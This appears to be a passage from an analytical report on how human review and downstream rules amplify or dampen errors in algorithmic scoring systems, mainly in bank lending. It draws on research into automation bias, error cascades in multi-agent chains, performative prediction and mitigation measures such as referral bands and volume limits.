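Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system. If disagreeing requires a ten-minute memo instead of one click, an officer with seven and a half minutes per application falls behind each time she disagrees. The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that people make fewer corrections when correcting takes even a little extra work. In Allegheny County, however, staff closed about a third of the "mandatory" reports without an investigation, even though a supervisor had to approve each closure.

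Making overrides harder can sometimes improve decisions. A rule that discouraged overrides would probably have improved the results of most of the bail judges, but it would also have held back the 10% who did better than the algorithm. A bank can avoid pushing officers to agree with the recommendation by asking them for a short reason in a random sample of decisions, whether or not they followed it. It can then compare the reasons with what the borrowers later did.

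Performance targets can have a similar effect. A manager who counts files closed per day rewards officers for agreeing quickly. If the bank investigates defaults only when an officer approved the loan against the recommendation, officers will learn that following the software is safer for their careers. This explanation fits a finding by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30–40% when bail judges received a recommendation to be lenient. She suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

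A decision-maker can also use a score to justify a decision already made for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny who selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive decisions. Anyone reading their written reasons would overestimate the score's influence. An organisation therefore can't measure reliance on a score just by counting how often staff mention it.

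### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

The remaining premise is that organisations count human review as a safeguard without knowing whether it works. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, such as spotting wrong outputs and correcting for bias. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security. They allow governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility because the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision.

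Green also said that overseers have many cases to review and little time for each (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An agency can make this worse by cutting staff after it introduces an algorithm, since each remaining employee then has more cases to review.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

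The hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many underestimated risks, which counts against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. But the results also support Green's demand for evidence, because a policy that only requires "human review" would apply equally to the hotline staff, who caught many errors, and the bail judges, most of whom made decisions worse.

His proposal also has a practical difficulty. Allegheny County's evidence came from an accidental fault after the tool was in use, and an earlier trial might not have predicted how staff would behave under real conditions. An agency could reduce this problem by starting with a small pilot and making wider use depend on the results. A private bank has no democratic process to approve its software, but it can require its managers to show that a review catches errors before they list it as a safeguard.

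### Measuring real reliance

The most direct test is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject. The organisation uses closed or invented cases, as in the earlier test with reversed recommendations. It also needs to know how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because someone who rejects at random will catch some errors too.

Suppose reviewers reject a share c of the software's wrong yes-or-no recommendations and a share f of its correct ones. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, reviewers correct e × c of all decisions and introduce errors in (1 − e) × f. Review therefore reduces total errors only if e is greater than f/(c + f).

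Take the rates from Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of correct ones. If a bank's officers behaved in the same way and its software was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, they would correct about 10 errors and introduce about 69. The review would begin to reduce the number of errors only if the software was wrong more than about 27% of the time. (This counts all errors as equally harmful. If the corrected errors are much worse than the new ones, the review may still be worthwhile.)

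The officers in this example would override about 79 recommendations per 1,000 but still let 40 of the 50 errors through. A manager who saw only the override rate might take it as a sign of careful review. The rate is therefore of little use unless the organisation also knows which of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

Planted errors should resemble the system's likely faults, such as an income with a missing digit or a record that belongs to someone else. Reviewers should also be able to find the errors from the evidence they can see, unless the purpose is to show that they need more evidence. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

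Text from a language model is harder to test because it can be partly right or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes. A reviewer may correct one sentence and accept the rest. An organisation can remove one decisive fact from a summary, such as a second mortgage, and check whether the reviewer finds it in the original file. Counting rejected recommendations would miss such errors of omission.

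Time per case is easier to measure, because most software already records when someone opens and closes a file. A bank can calculate how many decisions took less time than it takes to read the main documents. If officers decide half of all refusals in under a minute, they cannot have read those files properly. A long time is weaker evidence that an officer did read the file, since it may have been left open during lunch. Records of which documents an officer opened are more useful, and they can also show whether the officer stops looking for information after seeing a recommendation, as in the model by Chen and colleagues.

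An organisation can measure the output's influence by hiding it in a random sample of cases, which also shows how accurately people decide alone. The software's recommendations in those cases show how accurate it would have been alone, and similar cases with the output visible show how accurate the two are together. If people with the software do worse than the software alone, as they did with fake hotel reviews, human review is not making decisions more accurate on average.

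Another option is to let people decide first and then show them the output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this reduces over-reliance. That makes it a useful way of working, but a test that uses it changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. A bank that wants to know how its officers normally behave should hide the output in some cases and leave the usual screen unchanged in the others.

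To judge who was right, the bank needs to know how each case turned out, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it can use Angelova and colleagues' method. The most lenient officers approve some applicants whom stricter officers would have refused, and the bank can see whether those applicants repay. The method works only if some officers approve nearly everyone in a given range of scores, so a bank whose officers all follow the same recommendation will learn little from it.

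## How downstream rules enlarge an error

To estimate how many outcomes an error in a score will change, an organisation needs to know how strongly the score influences its decisions and how the rest of the downstream logic works, such as where a rule puts its cut-off, how many checks a case has to pass and which other systems read the score. The same error may change a few hundred decisions at one bank and several thousand at another. Downstream logic amplifies an error if it increases the resulting harm, and damps it if it reduces the harm.

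### Cases near the cut-off

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan, the bank refuses everyone below 680, and a fault makes all scores 20 points too low. The fault changes the decision only for people whose correct score is between 680 and 699, since everyone else stays on the same side of the cut-off.

If 0.2% of all applicants have each score in that range, there are 200 people at each point, and 4,000 cross the cut-off. In general, the number who cross is N × f × s, where N is the number of applicants, f is the share of them at each score point near the cut-off, and s is the size of the shift in points. In the Fair Isaac figures given earlier, 44 of every 1,000 borrowers between 680 and 719 defaulted. At that rate, if the bank refused all 4,000 applicants, it would avoid about 180 defaults and make about 3,800 false rejections.

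The share of applicants near the cut-off matters as much as the size of the shift. A lender with a cut-off of 520 might have only 0.02% of its applicants at each score near it, so the same fault would move 400 people across the cut-off. A lender that moves its cut-off therefore changes how much damage a later fault can do.

How many of the 4,000 get a different decision depends on the score's influence. The percentages below are illustrative.

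| Use of the score | Decisions that change with the output | Changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reads it beside the rest of the file | 10% | 400 |
| Software uses it to recommend a decision | 80% | 3,200 |
| A rule refuses applicants automatically | 100% | 4,000 |

The bank needs to know how much the score influences decisions on cases near the cut-off, which may differ from its average influence. Officers may read borderline files more carefully, or they may give up on them and follow the score.

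The formula assumes that the share of applicants per point is constant across the range. If it rises steadily from 0.2% at 680 to 0.3% twenty points higher, about 5,000 people cross the cut-off. Applicants who know the cut-off may also cluster just above it, for example by paying down a credit card until they reach 680. A bank can avoid the approximation by subtracting 20 points from last year's scores and counting how many applicants drop below the cut-off.

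Unlike the 20-point shift, random noise hardly changes the total number of refusals. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and the share of applicants per point is constant, about 1,600 applicants who should pass fall below the cut-off, and about 1,600 who should fail rise above it. A manager who watches the refusal rate would probably notice the shift, which raises the rate by four percentage points, but would miss the noise, even though it puts 3,200 people on the wrong side of the cut-off.

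### Checks in series

Many organisations send a case through several checks and stop it if it fails any of them. If each check wrongly rejects a share p of good cases, and the checks err independently, then n checks together reject a share 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of good cases. With five checks and an error rate of 2% each, that is 9.6%. The owner of each check sees an error rate of 2%, and there may be nobody responsible for the total.

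Extra checks also catch more bad cases. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad cases let only 1% past both if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases. In general, if each check misses a share m, the share that escapes both is m² + ρ × m × (1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When m is 10% and ρ is 0.5, 5.5% of bad cases escape both checks.

| How the errors overlap | Good cases stopped by five checks (2% each) | Bad cases missed by two checks (10% each) |
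|---|---|---|
| All checks err on the same cases | 2% | 10% |
| The checks err independently | 9.6% | 1% |
| No two checks err on the same case | 10% | 0% |

Overlap therefore reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. It often arises because the checks use the same data. If a program misreads an applicant's income, an affordability check and a debt check that use that figure will both go wrong.

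Making one model more accurate can also make the whole system worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the other models, according to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper on problems Google engineers met in maintaining such systems. Combinations of models often work well because the models make different mistakes. For example, a bank might use two independent checks that each miss 10% of bad cases, so that 1% escape both. If the bank replaces one with a check that misses only 5%, but the other check misses all of those cases too, the share that escapes both rises to 5%.

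Decisions that each treat groups equally can also treat them unequally when combined. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two groups. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of acceptance. Half of group A has low qualifications and a 50% chance, and the other half has high qualifications and is certain to be accepted. Both groups have an average acceptance rate of 75%.

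If everyone applies to two institutions and needs only one acceptance, 93.75% of group B succeed, compared with 87.5% of group A. If the chances stay the same but applicants must pass both decisions, group B does worse, with 56.25% succeeding compared with 62.5% of group A. An auditor who tested either decision alone would find no difference between the groups.

The gap in the first case is partly a technicality, as Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge, because the chances of people with different qualifications have moved closer together. When applicants must pass both decisions, those chances move further apart. A person with low qualifications sees their chance fall from 50% to 25%, while a highly qualified person is still certain to succeed.

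A rule that chooses between two fair systems can also produce an unfair result. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising space. The employer bids equally for qualified men and women, but the seller bids more for women, so fewer women see the job advertisement. The employer could raise its bids for women until men and women see the advertisement at the same overall rate. New mothers might still not see it, because the seller bids most for them. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing each component separately can't establish whether a whole system is fair.

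### Errors that change as they pass along a chain

In a dependency chain, each step uses the result of an earlier one, so a later step can build on an error and make it harder to recognise. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies this in a chain of four AI agents that produces financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth reviews the text without access to the filings.

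In one illustration, the first agent reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates that costs rose by 8.3%, the third attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the fourth approves the report because it is internally consistent. By then, a reader would have to reconstruct the calculation to find the mistake.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. A language model auditing the output without access to the correct figures flagged 72.0% of the errors at that stage but only 50.9% in the final report. Most of the decline came at the second and third steps, where other agents turned the numbers into calculations and then into prose.

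The researchers also placed an automatic check after each of the first three agents. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. All three missed 23.1% of the errors, only slightly fewer than the first check missed alone, so the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. If the checks had failed independently, 10.6% of the errors would have escaped all three.

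Some errors that the checks missed later dropped out of the text, and 16.2% survived in the final report. Without any checks, 60.7% survived. With a single check at the end, 58.4% survived, but that check was at a disadvantage because it could only flag errors and no later agent could correct them. A bank whose staff acted on such flags might do better.

Errors can also shrink along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, scored unsupported and false claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which suggests the later agents lost some correct content while removing errors. These agents had an advantage over those in the financial chain, because each received the original question as well as the earlier answers.

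But the experiment does not clearly separate an agent's position from the model it used. The third agents' average score is identical to LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's, so that model was apparently always the third agent. The decline may therefore reflect a difference between models rather than a benefit from passing the text along.

How agents work together also affects how much errors grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. Errors in the record of the agents' work multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked separately and their results were combined without being checked, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central agent coordinated and checked the work.

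These factors do not describe how often the final answer is wrong. If one agent failed on 10% of tasks, multiplying by 17.2 would give an impossible failure rate of 172%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit for final failures when a task has n independent parts, each with the same chance of error, and any surviving error spoils the result. The whole task then fails at most n times as often as one part. For example, a task with five parts, each with a 2% error rate, fails 9.6% of the time, or 4.8 times as often as one part. The limit does not hold if an error in one part causes errors in others, as happens in a dependency chain.

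Engineers often describe a step's effect on an error by its gain, the size of the error that comes out divided by the size of the error that goes in. Along a single chain, gains multiply, so three steps with gains of 2, 0.5 and 1.5 produce a final error 1.5 times the first. If the chain branches and joins again, the gains of the separate paths add. For example, an income error might affect a loan score through an affordability estimate with a gain of 0.5 and through a stability estimate with a gain of 0.3. The total gain is 0.8 if both push the score in the same direction, but 0.2 if they push in opposite directions.

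A single number for each system may be too crude to predict how much it will enlarge an error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly different groups of AI agents would respond to wrong information. Predictions from one overall gain correlated only weakly with the observed ranking (0.04 to 0.27). A second method measured each agent's response to four kinds of error and combined the responses along the paths between agents, which raised the correlations to between 0.83 and 0.85.

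The second method allows for errors that change type, as when a wrong fact leads to an unsupported conclusion. It was much better at ranking the responses than at predicting their size. The average prediction error fell only from 0.27–0.29 to 0.22–0.24, on measures that run from 0 to 1. An organisation could use such a model to decide which step to examine first, but not to forecast how many cases will go wrong.

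### Errors that return

An error can also feed back into the system that made it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A bank that overestimates a borrower's risk may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the default enters the data used to train the bank's next model.

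If an error feeds back with gain g each time, its total effect is the original error multiplied by 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. When g is between −1 and 1, this sum converges to 1/(1 − g). A gain of 0.5 doubles the original error, and a gain of 0.8 makes it five times as large.

Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate, and the bank always estimates their risk at 2 percentage points above the latest default rate. For each point of predicted risk above 10%, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which adds half a point to the actual default rate, so the gain is 0.5.

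| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 11% |
| Second | 13% | 11.5% |
| Third | 13.5% | 11.75% |
| After many rounds | 14% | 12% |

The prediction ends up 4 points above the rate at which these people would have defaulted without the error. But a bank that compares predictions with outcomes sees a gap of only 2 points, because the higher interest rate has raised the actual default rate by 2 points. With a gain of 0.8, the prediction would settle at 20% and the actual default rate at 18%. The gap would still be 2 points, although the borrowers would default almost twice as often as they would have at the ordinary interest rate.

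Correcting the method removes the accumulated error only gradually. With a gain of 0.8, the 10 extra points shrink to 8 in the next round, then to 6.4, and to about 1 after ten rounds. The bank could remove the effect faster by also resetting the interest rate.

The formula assumes that the gain stays the same and that the source of the error persists. If the error happens only once, it fades instead of settling at a higher level. A gain of 1 or more makes a persistent error grow until something else limits it, such as a legal maximum on interest rates.

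A negative gain means people or systems respond in the opposite direction to the prediction. For example, if drivers avoid a road because an app predicts heavy traffic, the road becomes less busy. With a gain of −0.5, an error settles at two-thirds of its original size. With a gain below −1, the response is so strong that each correction overshoots by more than the last. For yes-or-no outcomes, *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) also finds that the effect depends on the direction of the response and how quickly the developer updates the model.

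Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition for retraining to settle. It depends on three quantities:

- ε, which measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model;
- β, which limits how abruptly the slope of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) can change;
- γ, which is the minimum curvature of the loss.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the settled model by at most ε × β/γ. This factor plays a role similar to the gain, because retraining converges if the factor is below 1 and may never settle otherwise.

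Hard cut-offs can break the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction may cause a large change in what happens. In an example based on one of theirs, an agency sends help to a group of households if a model predicts at least a 50% chance of crisis. The help always works, and without it every household has a crisis. A model that predicts 100% triggers the help, so no crisis occurs. The agency retrains on that result, the new model predicts 0%, the help stops, and every household has a crisis. The predictions keep alternating between 100% and 0% with each retraining.

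Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that this reaches a stable result in a wider range of problems, and reports that it settled faster in tests.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable result is arbitrarily worse than the best available one. In the lending example, the bank could stop retraining once its predictions settle at 14%, and the error would continue to harm its borrowers.

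Choosing the model with the most accurate predictions does not necessarily solve the problem. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the predicted chance. With one choice of numbers in their formula, retraining settles at a prediction of 77%, and heads then comes up 77% of the time. A prediction of 90% would raise the chance of heads to 80%. That prediction would be wrong by 10 points, but its average squared error would be lower because the outcome would be more predictable. Similarly, a lender that judged its model only by squared error might prefer one that pushed risky borrowers closer to certain default.

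A bank can estimate the gain by varying its response at random. For example, it could offer the ordinary interest rate to a small random sample of borrowers whom the model rates as risky, and compare their defaults with those of similar borrowers who pay the higher rate. The experiment costs money if the model is right, but without it the bank can't tell how much of the risk it created itself.

### One signal with many readers

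A wrong signal does more harm when several systems read it. Yu and colleagues gave factual errors to AI agents answering questions that require information from several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all agents that read the shared input received it. In one group, accuracy dropped from 38% to 8%. The agents could no longer correct one another because they had all received the same wrong information.

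Organisations often average several estimates to reduce error. This works well for independent noise. If 25 scores each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average has a standard deviation of 4. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the scores share, so if every score is 20 points too low, the average is also 20 points too low.

Averaging scores cannot remove the noise they share. If the errors of n scores have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between each pair, the standard deviation of their average is σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If σ is 20 points and ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below about 11 points, however many scores the bank adds. Close agreement between the scores may then give false confidence, because it may reflect only their shared errors.

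Sharing a score also changes how the errors of different organisations add up for one person. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If they err independently, only one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If they use the same score and cut-off, 10,000 of those 100,000 are refused by all five. Each lender has the same error rate in both cases and would see nothing unusual in its own records.

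A shared algorithm can also lower the total quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use an algorithm that both can buy. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

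When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on a list that may already contain a mistake. If it used its own ranking, it would get a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of staff accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms have good reason to adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither did. Agreeing to avoid the algorithm is difficult because each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does.

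The result depends on conditions that some models of ranking errors meet but others may not, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm still improves the total. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss in a related hiring market and finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in some other models. Even if the loss in total quality is small, every firm may reject the same applicant, so an assessment of a shared score should consider individual applicants as well as the average.

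### Users that nobody knows about

Under American guidance, banks should consider risks that several models share, but a bank can do that only if it knows which systems use each score. Sculley and colleagues call a system an undeclared consumer if it uses a model's output without the team that runs the model knowing. This happens easily when the output is in a widely accessible file and engineers facing a deadline take the most convenient data.

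Undeclared consumers make it risky to change a model, even to improve it. Suppose the bank's scores are again 20 points too low for all 100,000 customers. The collections department copies the scores from a shared file and phones everyone below 640 to prevent late payments. Its staff notice that many of these customers never have trouble paying, so they lower the cutoff to 620. This cancels out the error, because a customer with a correct score of 640 appears in the file with 620.

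Months later, the team that runs the model finds the fault and corrects it. The team doesn't know about the collections department, which keeps its limit of 620. Customers with scores between 620 and 639 no longer receive a call. If 0.2% of customers have each score in that range, 4,000 people lose the help. The correction changes as many cases in collections as the original error did in lending.

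The same thing can happen between models. A model trained on a faulty signal learns to compensate for the fault, so silently correcting the signal can suddenly make the model's predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues also describe "correction cascades", in which developers build a second model to adjust the results of the first, and sometimes a third to adjust the second. For example, a bank might adjust its general credit score for students, then adjust the student score for international students. If the bank then improves the general score, both adjustments may become wrong.

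A cascade of models can eventually reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Developers can avoid this by training the first model to handle the different groups itself, or by taking on the extra work of a separate model for each group.

Undeclared consumers can also create hidden feedback loops. If the collections department's phone calls prevent some late payments, the customers' payment records improve. The next version of the model learns from those records and gives similar customers higher scores, so the department stops calling them and their late payments rise again. The team that runs the model sees only that its predictions have become less accurate, and cannot find the cause by retraining it.

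## How downstream rules shrink an error

The rules that turn a score into an action can also reduce the harm a wrong score does. A bank can hold back doubtful cases, cap the number of automatic decisions or keep the records it needs to reverse them. These measures require money or time, and one that works well against random noise may do nothing about a fault that shifts every score.

### The referral band and Chow's rule

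A lender that uses a single cut-off decides every application automatically, even when the score gives little reason to approve or refuse it. With a referral band, the lender automatically approves applicants with low estimated risk and refuses those with high estimated risk, and an officer decides the cases in between.

The right width depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Suppose a wrong approval costs 10,000, a wrong refusal 1,000 and a review 200. For an applicant with default risk p, approving costs 10,000 × p on average, and refusing costs 1,000 × (1 − p). Review by an officer who never makes a mistake costs 200 whatever the risk. That is cheaper than approving if p is above 2% and cheaper than refusing if p is below 80%, so she should review every case between those two values.

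The bank should send fewer cases to an officer who removes only half of the expected error cost. Half of 10,000 × p exceeds 200 only if p is above 4%, and half of 1,000 × (1 − p) exceeds 200 only if p is below 60%. An officer who always follows the machine removes none of the error cost, so the bank would waste 200 on every case it sent her.

| Share of expected error cost that review removes | Default risk of cases worth reviewing |
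|---|---|
| 100% | 2% to 80% |
| 50% | 4% to 60% |
| 25% | 8% to 20% |
| Less than 22% | None |

A bank therefore needs to know how good its reviewers are before it sets the band. People often follow wrong advice, so the bank shouldn't assume that its reviewers perform close to the level in the first row.

The calculation extends Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived in 1957 and revisited in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule sends a case to a person if the best automatic decision has a higher expected loss than a review. If both kinds of error carry the same loss and a review carries a fifth of it, the machine decides only when it is more than 80% sure, according to the formula in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to a review, which suits a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The lower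 rows of the table account for reviewers' mistakes.

The band reduces the effect of noise because many wrong scores no longer change what happens. Suppose an applicant's true risk is 5%, but noise raises the estimate to 12%. With a single cut-off at 9.1%, the best value for these costs, the bank refuses him at an expected cost of 950, when approving him would have cost 500. With a band from 2% to 80%, he goes to an officer whether the estimate is 5% or 12%.

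This approach requires a lot of reviewing. In the Fair Isaac figures given earlier, 1% of borrowers with scores of 720 or more defaulted, compared with 41% of those below 520. A bank with these costs and an officer who never made mistakes would refuse nobody automatically and send her almost everyone below 720, which would take more staff than most banks could afford.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that Chow also solved the problem for an organisation that can review only a limited share of its cases. The bank should then review the cases where a review saves the most, which has the same effect as raising the price of a review. At a price of 500 instead of 200, the perfect officer's band shrinks to between 5% and 50%.

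Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) advise against using it with estimated probabilities in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer. Suppose a badly calibrated model gives a risk of 1.5% to people who default 7.5% of the time. The bank would approve them all without a review that would have saved several times its cost. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to choose the thresholds from the rates of correct and false alarms the model produced on past cases at each possible cut-off. Another remedy is to use different thresholds for different classes, which gave better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*.

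A band can also miss a case that is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar cases turn out differently, from novelty, where the model has seen few or no similar cases. A self-employed diver with income in three currencies may get a confident estimate of 1% because the model extrapolates from salaried employees. Most standard prediction models can't detect novelty, so the bank needs a separate filter that compares each application with the training data and refers the unusual ones.

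### Learning to defer

A referral band uses only the machine's uncertainty. Learning to defer, a method that dates from 2018, also uses the reviewer's likely accuracy. A second model learns from past cases when the machine and the reviewer each tend to be right, and sends each new case to whichever seems more likely to be right. An uncertain case stays with the machine if reviewers usually do even worse on similar cases.

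The method has had mixed results with real readers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested it on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without help from AI. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Classic learning to defer reached 92.0%, so routing the cases was no more accurate than using the AI for all of them.

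The researchers then added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with about 38% of cases going to a radiologist. This was the best result from many versions of the routing model, on a small set of images. Because each radiologist had read too few images, the researchers also had to merge the answers of up to ten of them into one artificial reader. On two larger sets, the classic method did beat the AI and the radiologists, but there the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the effect of its help.

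In fact-checking, showing people an AI's estimate made much less difference. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measured how accurately people judged statements after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was true. When the AI was confident, people gave its estimate too little weight and did worse than they would have by following it. The best design automated those cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases barely improved accuracy, since an estimate near 50% contains little information.

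The benefit of human review also shrank as the AI improved. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best design would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate covers one task, and the participants were not professional fact-checkers, but it suggests that an organisation should recalculate its referral band whenever it replaces the model.

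Training the routing model requires records of what reviewers decided and who turned out to be right. Most methods learn from a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). If experienced reviewers leave, the model may keep sending cases to a group that is no longer good at them.

### Volume limits and automatic suspension

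A volume limit caps how many actions a score can trigger in a given time. UK investment firms that trade by algorithm must have such a limit. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications an hour and normally refuses 40 of them. A fault then gives every applicant the lowest possible score, and three hours pass before anyone notices. Without a limit on automatic refusals, the bank refuses 480 people it would have approved. If automatic refusals stop after 60 in any hour and resume in the next, that number falls to 144. If they stay off until an employee restarts them, it falls to about 48.

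The limit does not catch smaller faults. The 20-point shift described earlier raises the refusal rate by four percentage points, or from 40 to 48 refusals an hour, which is still below the limit. A busy day can also trigger the limit when nothing is wrong, because 350 applications an hour would produce 70 ordinary refusals.

For smaller shifts, the bank can compare recent scores with past ones and suspend the gate if they differ too much. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, the average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A shift of 20 points is eight times as large, so the check would almost certainly catch it. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 points is much harder to detect because it leaves the average unchanged and raises the standard deviation of the scores only from 80 to about 82.5.

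The check does not distinguish a fault from a real change. An advertising campaign aimed at students may lower the average score even though every score is correct. A check with a limit of three standard errors also gives a false alarm about once in 370 runs when nothing has changed, which is roughly once a year for a daily check and once every two weeks for an hourly check that runs day and night. Missing a problem is more serious than a false alarm. If a recession makes borrowers with the same scores more likely to default, the scores may still look normal, and the bank has to compare them with actual defaults to detect the change.

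A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that a change introduces. If a bank first tried a new version of its model on 1% of applicants, the 20-point fault would move 40 people across the cut-off instead of 4,000. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other sites, now releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its measurements worsen, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026). For one of its systems, changes reach customers on the free plan first, which protects paying customers but exposes free ones to more of the errors. A bank would detect a fault later than Cloudflare would, because bad loans take months to appear and web errors take minutes.

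### Safe defaults for missing scores

Cloudflare made these changes after two outages, one of which involved a system that filled in missing scores. The company's model gives each web request a score that estimates whether it comes from a person or a bot, and customers can write rules that block requests with certain scores. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled one of the model's input files with duplicate entries. Cloudflare's newer software crashed and returned error pages, while its older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero (Cloudflare, 2025).

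The fault caused false rejections only where customers used the score as a gate. Customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many genuine visitors. Customers on the same software whose rules did not use the score saw no effect, although their requests also scored zero.

Zero was a poor default because the blocking rules treated it like any other score. A missing score should have its own value, such as "none", and every rule that uses the score should handle that value explicitly. Cloudflare now tries to "fail stale", falling back on the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, the system either fails open and lets traffic through, or fails closed and stops it, depending on which does less harm. Under the new procedures, the bot system would fail open.

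If a bank uses an open default, approving applications whose fraud score is missing, fraudsters have a reason to prevent scoring, for example by entering an address that the scoring system can't read. The bank can reserve the open default for general outages and otherwise send applications with missing scores to an officer.

### Expiry dates

Once a score passes its expiry date, the system treats it as missing. To choose the date, a bank can score the same people twice, some months apart, and see how far their scores have moved. Suppose the typical change is 5 points after one month, 10 after four and 15 after nine. If the changes follow a bell curve, an applicant who scored 700 has almost no chance of being below a cut-off of 680 after one month, about a 2% chance after four months and about a 9% chance after nine.

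Someone who scored 800 is very unlikely to have fallen to the cut-off since, so the bank could keep using scores well away from the cut-off for longer. It also needs to record the date of the information behind each score, because a score calculated today from last winter's credit record is as old as that record.

Setting an expiry date on scores conflicts with using old scores when the scoring system is down. If the system breaks down for a week and scores expire after a day, the bank loses the old scores just when it needs them. The bank could set two dates for each score, one after which it should request a new score and a later one after which it must not use the old one.

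### Letting some cases past the gate

A lender can measure its false rejections by approving a small random sample of the people its rule would refuse. The cost depends on how many people it approves this way and which part of the refused group they come from.

Suppose the bank approves 200 randomly chosen applicants whom the rule would have refused, and 40 of them default. At the costs used above, the bank loses 400,000 on the defaults and gains 160,000 from the 160 good customers, so the test costs 240,000. The bank learns that about 80% of the people it refuses would have repaid, with a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. If it samples only applicants just below the cut-off, with an average risk of 12%, the expected cost falls to 64,000. This narrower test shows whether the cut-off is in the right place, but it doesn't measure how often people with much lower scores would repay.

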